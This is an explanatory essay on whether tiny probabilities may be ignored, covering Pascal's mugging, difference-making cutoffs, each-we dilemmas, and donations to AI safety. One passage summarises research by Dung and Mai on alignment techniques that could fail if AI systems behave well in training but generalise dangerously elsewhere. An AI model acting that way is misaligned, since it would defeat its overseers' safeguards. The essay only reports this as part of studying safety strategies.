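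Tail discounting ranks outcomes by how good they are, not by what causes them, so it groups extinction by asteroid with extinction by AI. If AI alone brings the total probability of extinction to 1 in 1,000, a cutoff of one in a billion removes only a millionth of that total, even if extinction is the worst possible outcome and therefore at the bottom of the ranking. Any reduction in the total still counts, including a reduction in the asteroid risk.

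Kosonen considers the objection that this is a defect, since a cutoff was meant to ignore very improbable things. A related result is harder to accept. If Pascal thinks he has a reasonable chance of going to heaven, then outcomes as good as the mugger's thousand quadrillion happy days are no longer in the tail, and under tail discounting he should hand over his wallet. This is because tail discounting ignores only improbable levels of value, so it still counts improbable ways of reaching a level that he already has some chance of reaching.

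### The "no difference" argument

The "no difference argument", as Kosonen calls it, is that people should ignore their chance of affecting whether an existential catastrophe happens because that chance is so small. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls it the strongest of three arguments from small probabilities against prioritizing the far future. The other two are that the risks themselves are negligible and that too few people are likely to live in the future.

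The best reason to apply the cutoff to the chance of preventing a catastrophe is that a cutoff on the probability of outcomes fails to stop some of the gambles that made people want a cutoff. In a case Kosonen takes from a 2021 paper by Balfour, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organization is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery that makes a certain ale also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. He has forgotten his wallet, but says Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint of the ale.

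Suppose Pascal gives this story a one in a quadrillion chance of being true and expects 12 trillion people to live in the future. The pint then saves 0.012 lives on average, about as many as $50 spent on malaria nets. An outcome-based cutoff of one in a million does not let him dismiss the story, because the probability of extinction from all causes is far above the cutoff and the pint lowers that probability slightly. State discounting does let him dismiss it, because he can ignore the state in which the pint saves the world.

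The stranger adds that Pascal will face this kind of mugging every waking moment, since he must always ask which of his actions is least likely to destroy the future of humanity. One reader of Kosonen's interview similarly recalls believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. Without some way of dismissing the thought, the reader would have put a lot of effort into not moving.

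The argument also applies to real philanthropy. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes a hypothetical in which funders have already paid for all the good projects and the next applicant is "Goofus", a researcher whose work would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, funding Goofus saves 10,000 lives on average. The post supports treating that chance as zero and giving to a charity that helps people now. To justify this choice, a cutoff would have to apply to Goofus's chance of preventing extinction, because extinction itself is not improbable.

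If someone wants a cutoff so that they don't give up real benefits for a negligible chance of success, they have good reason to apply it to their own chance of preventing the catastrophe. But it is hard to state a rule that does this without producing absurd results in other cases.

### How many states are there?

Shivani's table has three rows because Kosonen divided the possibilities by whether her donation decides the outcome. AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, and each could have its own row. As with outcomes, if the states are divided finely enough, the probability of every state falls below the cutoff, including those in which nothing goes wrong.

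Kosonen thinks there are only two ways to divide states that aren't arbitrary: as finely as possible, or by grouping possibilities whose outcomes are equally good. The second way does not produce the three rows. A catastrophe in 2090 is less bad than one in 2040, because people have fifty more years of life first, so the two belong to different states. Suppose a government programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that could strike in any of 900 months, and the loss is slightly smaller the later it comes. The chance that the programme prevents it in a particular month is about 1 in 900,000. At a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, the government would ignore every one of these states and cancel the programme, even though its overall chance of preventing the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000.

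A defender could insist on the three rows, because "Will my act decide whether this happens?" is a natural question for a donor. But the answer would still depend on whether "this" means extinction, extinction caused by AI, or extinction caused by an AI-designed virus. The problem is less serious for Shivani than for the government, because the probability of her middle row, 1 in 10 billion, is already below most cutoffs, and dividing the row further can only lower it.

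### Two space programmes

State discounting can also favour an option that is certain to turn out no better than another and might turn out worse. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state.

In Kosonen's example, humanity will survive for one billion years if it stays on Earth. Two equally expensive space programmes might extend that. The table gives humanity's lifespan in billions of years, and the cutoff is set unrealistically high, just above 2%.

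| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 3% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| E₂ | 1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| E₃ | 1% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| E₄ | 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programme 1 is better because it does as well as Programme 2 in three of the events and gives humanity three billion more years in E₂. But suppose a discounter compares each programme separately with doing nothing and groups events that lead to the same result.

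- **Programme 1** has a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The 2% is below the cutoff, so she ignores it and scales up the rest: (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) / 0.98 ≈ 1.03.
- **Programme 2** has a 4% chance of two billion years and a 1% chance of five billion. She ignores the 1%: (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) / 0.99 ≈ 1.04.

She mistakenly picks Programme 2. She ignores E₂ when she evaluates Programme 1, where it brings five billion years, but counts it when she evaluates Programme 2, where it brings only two billion, so she in effect penalizes Programme 1 for its better outcome.

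She could avoid this by comparing the options with one another instead of with doing nothing, but then her preferences can form a cycle. In Kosonen's example, the cutoff is 2%, and chances of exactly 2% still count.

| Option | Chance of AI catastrophe | Other lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 5% | 2 |
| Mixed AI safety | 4% | 1 |
| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |

Pure AI safety beats the nets because a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count. The nets beat mixed AI safety because a difference of one point is too small to count, and saving two lives is better than saving one. Mixed AI safety beats pure AI safety because their difference is also one point, and saving one life is better than saving none. Each option loses to another, so a donor offered all three has no best option.

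If she compares all three, the two-point difference between the nets and pure AI safety splits into two states of 1% each. She ignores both and buys nets. But without the mixed option, which she was not going to choose anyway, she switches to pure AI safety. Kosonen finds it implausible that adding another way to reduce the risk should make it harder to justify reducing the risk at all.

### Do the outcome-based methods do better?

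Naive discounting also violates statewise dominance, as in the case of the two playground paints. Letting ignored outcomes break ties doesn't always prevent this, as Kosonen shows with an example involving two free lottery tickets and a cutoff of 3%.

| Probability | Ticket A | Ticket B |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 49% | $0 | $0 |

Ticket B pays $90 more than Ticket A in the second row and the same in every other row. The chance of winning $100 is 1% with Ticket A and 2% with Ticket B, so naive discounting ignores that prize for both tickets. It then scales up the remaining probabilities to total 1, which makes Ticket A worth 0.50 × $10 / 0.99, or about $5.05, and Ticket B worth 0.49 × $10 / 0.98, or $5.00. Naive discounting therefore ranks Ticket A strictly higher, so a tie-breaking rule would not apply.

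Tail discounting correctly selects Ticket B. It removes the top and bottom 3% of each ticket's prize distribution, which leaves the same mixture of $10 and nothing. Both tickets are then worth about $5.11, and the tie-breaker favours Ticket B. It picks Programme 1 in the space example in the same way. Tail discounting is still vulnerable to the money pump, but it avoids these problems with dominance.

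The difference-making reading can also use the outcome-based reading's method. Kosonen describes a variant, baseline tail discounting, that calculates how much better or worse an act makes things in each state than doing nothing would. It ranks these differences from the greatest loss to the greatest gain and ignores both ends of the ranking. The result no longer depends on how anyone divides the states, and it favours Programme 1. Shivani's donation still counts for nothing, because its only large benefit has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and falls in the ignored end. The "no difference" argument therefore survives the objections about states and space programmes, but it still needs a reason why someone who wants to do good should measure her success by the difference she makes.

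### Why should it matter who makes the difference?

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the benevolent desire for the world to go better from the desire to be the one who makes it better, though the two usually lead to the same actions. In one example, Jacinta and Abdullah both see a child drowning in a pond with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta jumps in ahead of him because she wants to do good herself. Her motive is not pure benevolence, since the child would be safer with Abdullah.

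Jacinta could correct this by asking how much better her choice makes things than doing nothing would. This measure can also mislead people. Jon hears of a landslide in the next town. If it is severe, his help will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, his help will save two and one will die. Jon hopes for a severe landslide because he would save more people. Greaves and colleagues compare him to a patient who hopes for a worse illness so that treatment can restore more years of life. Jon's wish does no harm, since he can't choose the size of the landslide.

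The motive can change what people do when they are uncertain what effect they will have, as Greaves and colleagues show with a coin toss. The numbers below measure how good the world will be. Greaves and colleagues don't specify the size of the small bonus in their example, so it is set at 1 here.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

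Suppose the world will have a value of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, which gives an even chance of 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, which gives an even chance of 10 or 21 and is therefore better. A person who dislikes risk in her own impact may still choose Option A to be sure of having helped, although it gives everyone worse prospects. Her choice violates stochastic dominance, the principle behind Tarsney's cutoff, because Option B is at least as likely as Option A to reach any level of value and more likely to reach 21.

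In a footnote, Greaves and colleagues say that ignoring tiny probabilities of making a difference leads to very similar problems. Suppose, for example, that the risk of AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the cutoff is 1 in 1,000,000, and a donor can support one of two projects.

- **The replacement project** removes the existing danger completely but creates a new one that is just as bad and very slightly less likely. The total risk falls by 1 in 10 billion.
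- **The reduction project** lowers the existing danger by 1 in 5 billion and has no other effect.

A donor who applies the cutoff to the chance that she makes a difference would choose the replacement project, even though the reduction project leaves the world safer. The replacement project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and nearly the same chance of causing one. Both chances are above the cutoff, so she counts them and the tiny gap between them. The reduction project's 1 in 5 billion chance is below the cutoff, so she ignores it.

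The same rule can let people ignore small risks that they impose. Under a difference-making cutoff of one in a million, physicists could have ignored a 1 in 50 million chance that their collider would destroy the Earth. If the cutoff had applied to the total chance of the Earth being destroyed by any cause, the collider's contribution would have counted.

### Can the desire be defended?

Many donors who understand these results still prefer to be fairly sure of achieving something. Greaves and colleagues suggest that these donors want their lives to have meaning. Someone who pays for malaria nets can believe that some children grew up because of her, while someone who pays for work to prevent extinction will almost certainly have made her sacrifice for nothing. Greaves and colleagues say this is why Monton thinks it irrational for altruists to maximize expected value in such cases.

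Greaves and colleagues doubt that the motive is coherent. If a donor finds meaning in being benevolent, it is odd for her to find it in choices that benevolence would reject, and they call the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house". This objection is persuasive against a donor who says she only wants to help, but less so against one who admits that she also wants something for herself. Greaves and colleagues do not claim that only benevolence matters, and a person who gives away a tenth of her income has some claim to choose a cause that will keep her giving.

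Snowden (2015) argues that aversion to risk is unjustified in altruistic choices, so someone who donates only once should support a single charity instead of spreading the money to be safe. But people give over many years, and a run of failures may discourage them, so favouring safer charities in the short term can be a reasonable way to stay motivated. This reasoning supports that habit, not a cutoff for ignoring small probabilities, and it doesn't apply to donors whose motivation doesn't depend on visible success.

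*Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs to the theory. One is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with doing nothing. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, Option A gives 10 and 20, and Option B gives 10 and 21. Option A then improves on doing nothing by 10 and 10, and Option B by 10 and 11, so Option B wins. The same change would fix the choice between the two AI projects. After sorting, each project improves only a tiny share of the possibilities. Both shares are below the cutoff, so a tie-breaker based on expected value selects the reduction project. Shivani's donation would still get no weight when compared with the nets.

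*Better difference-making views* acknowledges that most of these repairs let the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available, as in the example with the mixed AI charity. Some could also favour long shots even more strongly than expected value does, which would defeat the purpose for anyone who adopted a cutoff to avoid long shots.

Defenders also have to say what making a difference means. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes between valuing an action only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened and valuing it for lowering the probability of one. Two of its three models of difference-making assume the stricter meaning. On the looser meaning, Shivani is certain to make a difference, because her donation is certain to lower the probability by 10⁻¹⁰, so a cutoff would not exclude that effect. The stricter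 meaning is more natural, because a lower probability helps nobody unless it prevents something. But it makes the value of her donation depend entirely on the state in which the donation averts the catastrophe, which she is supposed to ignore.

A donor might object that her chance of preventing a catastrophe is too vague, rather than too small. Trials show roughly how many lives nets save, while the 1 in 10 billion figure comes from guesses. Greaves and colleagues reply that this favours nets only if she dislikes vagueness about her own effect, rather than about the world's prospects. The overall risk to humanity is already very uncertain, and they see no particular reason to think that working to reduce it makes those prospects vaguer.

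The outcome-based reading is therefore better for someone who wants only that the catastrophe not happen. The difference-making reading fits someone deciding how much of her own life to risk on a very small chance of success, which was Monton's original concern. So she could reasonably refuse to give up her savings for a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving the world, but she should not conclude that the chance is worth nothing to the people it might save.

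### Whose decisions depend on the answer?

The choice between the readings matters most to people with little influence. For Shivani, the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and the probability that she prevents it is 1 in 10 billion. Most of the cutoffs people have proposed for conduct fall between the two. For someone who gives $100, the probability of preventing the catastrophe is 1 in a trillion. A cutoff of one in a million on the chance of making a difference rules out giving to AI safety for almost all such donors, unless they may count what other people give.

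On the same cautious figures, a foundation that spends $1 billion has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. That is above one in a million, so its spending counts on both readings. But applying the cutoff to the chance of making the difference has an odd result. If the foundation adds $10,000 to its grant, the larger grant lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 plus another 1 in 10 billion, compared with giving nothing. Because the total is above the cutoff, the extra 1 in 10 billion counts too. If Shivani gives the same $10,000 to the same laboratory, her donation counts for nothing, even though it pays for the same research.

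The foundation's result also depends on what counts as "doing nothing". If it renews the grant automatically every year, doing nothing might mean letting the renewal go through, and the extra $10,000 would then be as negligible as Shivani's. Greaves and colleagues accept a fixed baseline for the sake of argument, but note that any preference of this kind faces a problem if there is no clear baseline.

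The distinction matters less for governments. Shulman and Thornley's programme would reduce the decade's total risk, which is about 1 in 54, by at least 1 in 1,000. The distinction would affect the decision only if the cutoff fell between those two figures, and few people would let a government ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5 billion lives.

For an AI developer, the probability of a catastrophe and the chance of preventing it can be almost the same. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe. If it holds the model back, it prevents that catastrophe unless a competitor releases something equally dangerous. Even if a competitor would do so half the time, the company still has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Both probabilities are above a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, so the company cannot use that cutoff to excuse the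 release.

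## Do many negligible contributions add up to something that counts?

On cautious figures, a $10,000 donation to AI safety has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, but 100,000 such donations together have about a 1 in 100,000 chance. A donor with a cutoff of one in a million would ignore the first chance and act on the second. If she may judge her gift by what the whole group can achieve, the difference-making reading no longer rules out giving. The main argument for letting her do so is that if people each ignore their own small chance, they can allow a disaster they would probably have prevented together.

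### A billion missiles

An asteroid is heading for Earth and will kill everyone unless something deflects it. A billion people each own a missile, which costs a moderate sum to fire and has a one in a billion chance of knocking the asteroid off course. Rethink Priorities discusses this case, which draws on examples from Richard Yetter-Chappell and Kosonen, with a cutoff of 1 in 100 million. Each missile's chance is below the cutoff, so everyone saves the money and the asteroid hits. If they had all fired, and each missile's success was independent of the others', the chance of at least one success would have been:

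1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 63%

An owner's chance of making the difference is smaller than one in a billion, because her missile matters only if all the others miss. If everyone else fires, there is a 37% chance that they all miss, so her chance of saving the world is about 1 in 2.7 billion. With 8 billion lives at stake, firing still saves about three lives on average.

Methods that apply the cutoff to outcomes can fail here too. If nobody else fires, humanity's chance of survival is one in a billion with her missile and zero without it, so tail discounting ignores survival in both cases. Once ten other people have fired, survival is likely enough to count, and tail discounting also counts the extra chance that her missile adds. Published estimates for AI put the probabilities of both survival and catastrophe far above one in a billion, so the problem there mainly affects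 the difference-making reading.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls such cases each-we dilemmas. A theory produces one when each person does better by its standards but everyone together does worse. Parfit thought theories that judge acts only by their outcomes could not produce these dilemmas, because they give everyone the same aim. The missile owners share an aim but still fail, because each applies the cutoff to her own chance.

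A defender of cutoffs might borrow what Parfit says about self-interest. When everyone pursues their own interests, everyone can end up worse off, but Parfit denies that the theory of self-interest then fails in its own terms, because each person who follows it still does what is best for herself. This defence suits Monton, whose concern was that a person should not ruin her one life for a tiny chance of success. It does not help someone who only wants the asteroid stopped, because by that standard every owner has failed.

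### Voters and engineers

Elections are the usual real-life comparison. Parfit puts the chance of casting the deciding vote in a large, closely divided American state at about 1 in 100 million, in a country that then had 200 million people. The expected benefit of a vote is therefore twice what the average American would gain from the better candidate's victory, so voting is worthwhile if that gain is more than half the burden of voting. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, had already used this calculation against writers who held that people should ignore such chances, and so had no reason to vote or to support a revolutionary movement. Lewis extends the point to petitions and protests, where one more signature or marcher is just as unlikely to be decisive.

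The comparison is imperfect because low turnout partly corrects itself. If most voters stay home, each remaining vote is more likely to decide the result, and at some point that chance rises above the cutoff. A missile's chance never rises above one in a billion, even if nobody else fires, so people who ignore it have no such reason to reconsider.

In Parfit's other example, engineers ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Suppose each component of a nuclear reactor has a one in a million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If there are 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, the engineers run this risk 100,000 times a day, and the chance of a catastrophe within ten days is 63%. Similarly, if 1,000 AI models each carry an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 1%, even though developers using Buffon's cutoff could ignore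 the risk from each model.

The blog post *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* points out that a cutoff can oddly imply that one person should reject a project because her chance of success is too small, yet a group of 100 people with about 100 times the chance should go ahead with it. The post puts a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Its guess for a talented person who spends a lifetime trying to avert a global catastrophe is only ten to a hundred times smaller.

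### Using the group's chance

Kosonen argues that anyone who wants to keep a cutoff and avoid these dilemmas must take other people's choices into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Kosonen calls this collective difference-making.

One way to avoid these dilemmas is to choose an extremely low cutoff. Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion nearly avoids them for people alive today. If each of 8 billion people ignored one chance just below it, those chances would add up to no more than about 1 in 250,000. With a cutoff of one in a billion, they could add up to near certainty. But no cutoff is low enough for every group, since people may face many such choices and the future may contain far more people.

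The alternative is to keep the cutoff and apply it to the group's total chance. If the total is above the cutoff, nobody in the group may ignore her share. Monton and Nicholas Smith treat one person's repeated choices this way, assuming that a rational person can commit herself to a plan, but a billion strangers have no comparable way to commit one another.

Passing this test means only that each person's chance of making a difference is counted at its true size, which doesn't settle what anyone should do. For example, if 20 billion missiles were already on their way, one more would almost certainly be useless, and its owner would do better to save the money.

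Kosonen cites the philosopher Dietz for the view that groups, like individuals, have reasons to act, even if their members have never coordinated. If so, the missile owners have a reason to stop the asteroid together, which gives each of them a reason to do her part and to care about the group's chance of success. Parfit defends a similar principle for people who would make things better if enough of them acted, and best if they all did. But it applies only if each person believes that enough of the others will act. If every owner expects the others to do nothing, none of them has a duty to act under this principle, even though the asteroid will hit if they don't.

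Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, doubts that such reasons are enough by themselves. Nefsky adapts a case from Parfit in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to give to ten thousand thirsty men in a desert. A cart will divide the water equally, so each pint gives each man about a drop, which seems too little to make a difference. If someone thinks her pint is useless, telling her to do her part doesn't answer her, because it is unclear how adding a useless pint could be part of relieving anyone's thirst. If doing her part only means expressing concern, she could do that by holding up a banner and keep her water. A missile owner who counts her own chance as zero could raise the same objection.

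Nefsky's solution is that an act can help without making the difference. It helps if it could be part of what causes a good result, and if that result might fail to happen partly because too few people act. Kosonen suggests that an AI safety donor might help in this sense, although it is unclear whether Nefsky would extend the idea to cases like the asteroid, where any missile could succeed alone.

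Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, objects that Nefsky's account gives strange results when machines replace the other givers. If one machine will release either 9,999 pints or none, adding another pint seems pointless, yet the men might still go thirsty for lack of water. Nefsky could reply that only people's acts count. A person would then have a reason to add her pint alongside 9,999 people but not alongside 9,999 machines, each as likely to contribute as a person, even though her pint would have the same effect in both cases.

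Kosonen also considers theories on which people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. "Fire your missile" is presumably such a rule. But a rule of counting small chances at their true size would have the same result and leave no role for a cutoff.

The last support is evidential decision theory, which recommends the act whose choice is evidence of the best expected results, whether or not the act causes them. An owner who resembles the others can treat her decision to fire as evidence that they will fire too. If nobody would otherwise fire and the cutoff is 1 in 100 million, her decision would need to be good evidence of nine other launches, because ten missiles together reach the cutoff. On the cautious figures, an AI safety donor with a cutoff of one in a million would need evidence of 9,999 other gifts of $10,000. That is a lot to infer from one's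 own choice, and if other people's decisions are not closely related to hers, the theory gives her no reason to count the group's chance.

### Who belongs to the group?

Someone who uses the group's chance has to decide whether the group includes children, animals, future generations or intelligent aliens. Under evidential decision theory, it includes anyone who reasons similarly. The group could instead be limited to people engaged in a common effort, but the same dilemma can then arise with whoever is left out. Kosonen imagines asteroids heading for many planets, each with one defence system that has a tiny chance of success. If the inhabitants consider only their own planet, they all ignore that chance and no planet survives, although at least one would probably have been saved if they had all tried.

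Including everyone makes a person's duties depend on what strangers do. In the missile case, a woman who owns the only missile on Earth has a one in a billion chance of saving the world, and under the rule she may ignore it. If a billion other people fire as well, she must count her chance, which is odd because her chance of making the difference has fallen to 1 in 2.7 billion.

She will also rarely know how many other people face similar choices, and Kosonen describes how this can make her reasoning circular. Suppose she thinks there is a tiny probability that countless others face them. If she ignores this possibility, the group is small and she is right to ignore her own chance, but if she takes it into account, the group is vast and she is right not to. With a large enough group, she might never be able to ignore anything.

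### When the chances are not independent

Pooling attempts raises the total chance of success only if some can succeed when others fail. If a billion people give their wallets to the same mugger, and the chance that he has magical powers is one in a billion, the chance that anyone gets a reward is still one in a billion, because every reward depends on whether he has the powers. Kosonen makes this point with a far larger crowd. It explains how someone can consider the group's combined chance in the asteroid case and still refuse the mugger.

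Many real cases lie between the two. For example, the missiles might all use one design, which may or may not be able to deflect an asteroid. In every row of this table, a single missile has the same overall chance of success, one in a billion.

| Chance that the design can work | Each missile's chance if it can | Chance that at least one of a billion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1 billion | 63% |
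| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | Certain | 1 in 1 billion |

The group's chance can never be higher than the chance that the shared design works. The bottom row is the mugger's case.

This also helps to decide which efforts to group together. If the group were everyone trying to prevent extinction, it would include Pascal when he buys the stranger in the pub a pint of ale to save humanity, and his pint would count. It makes more sense to group him with other people who act on the same story. The chance that the story is true remains one in a quadrillion, however many of them buy a pint.

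Goofus, the researcher whose work would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰, fails for a different reason. Even if all 8 billion people did equally unpromising work and their chances were independent, together they would lower the risk by about 1 in 12 billion, which is below Tarsney's cutoff.

### Does AI safety resemble the missiles or the mugger?

Many AI safety projects rely on the same assumptions about how AI will develop, so they are not independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) explain why this matters for safeguards. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

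Dung and Mai check seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods share almost all their weaknesses. One of these is the common practice of rewarding a model for answers that people approve of. Six of the seven could fail if systems behave well in training but apply what they learned in dangerous ways elsewhere.

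Some combinations of techniques look better. One pairs debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, with a technique that alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that only one of the seven conditions, dangerous generalization, would defeat both. They base these judgements on theoretical analysis, not experiments, and call them highly exploratory.

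Shared weaknesses limit what a larger field can achieve, but the limit may still be far above the cutoffs. Suppose all technical safety research depends on one assumption, such as that future systems will learn much as today's do, and the assumption has a 10% chance of being true. The research then has at most a 10% chance of success, however many researchers join. That limit is a thousand times Buffon's cutoff, whereas the limit for Bostrom's mugger is one in 10 quadrillion. Work on laws or on slowing development might succeed even if the assumption is false.

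AI safety as a whole is therefore much closer to the case of missiles with an uncertain design than to the mugger. A single line of research can be closer to the mugger if its success depends on a theory that almost no one believes. Hiring more people to do that research would not make the theory more likely to be true.

### How many donors would it take?

The group's chance of making a difference must also be above the cutoff. Kosonen treats the 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk from $1 billion of spending as non-negligible. It is above Condorcet's cutoff but only a tenth of Buffon's, so under Buffon's cutoff, 100,000 people who gave $10,000 each could still ignore their combined effect.

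The table shows how many gifts of $10,000 would bring the group's chance up to each cutoff, assuming $1 billion removes 1% of the risk and later gifts are as useful as earlier ones. The risk estimates are Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, the tournament superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100, and the AI researchers' median.

| Cutoff | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 5% |
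|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's, 1 in 1 billion | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Lewis's, 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 2,600 | 200 |
| Condorcet's, 1 in 144,768 | 69,000 | 18,000 | 1,400 |
| Buffon's, 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 260,000 | 20,000 |

The other donors have to be people who might really give. Nefsky observes that if a whole city crowded onto one quiet street, the crush could be deadly, but that this gives nobody a reason to avoid the street when no such crowd is likely. Similarly, a donor cannot make her gift count by imagining a million others. If she expects total spending of about $1 billion and accepts the 0.1% risk, her gift counts at Condorcet's cutoff but not at Buffon's. To reach Buffon's, she would need to expect about $10 billion or believe the risk is at least 1%.

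Kosonen concludes that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine the case for prioritizing the far future, whether or not collective difference-making is plausible. If it is plausible, the group's chance is large enough to count. If it isn't, discounting leads to each-we dilemmas and is itself implausible. But whether the group's chance is large enough depends on the cutoff. Someone who uses Buffon's cutoff, accepts the cautious figures and expects others to give $1 billion can consider the whole group's chance and still judge it too small to act on.
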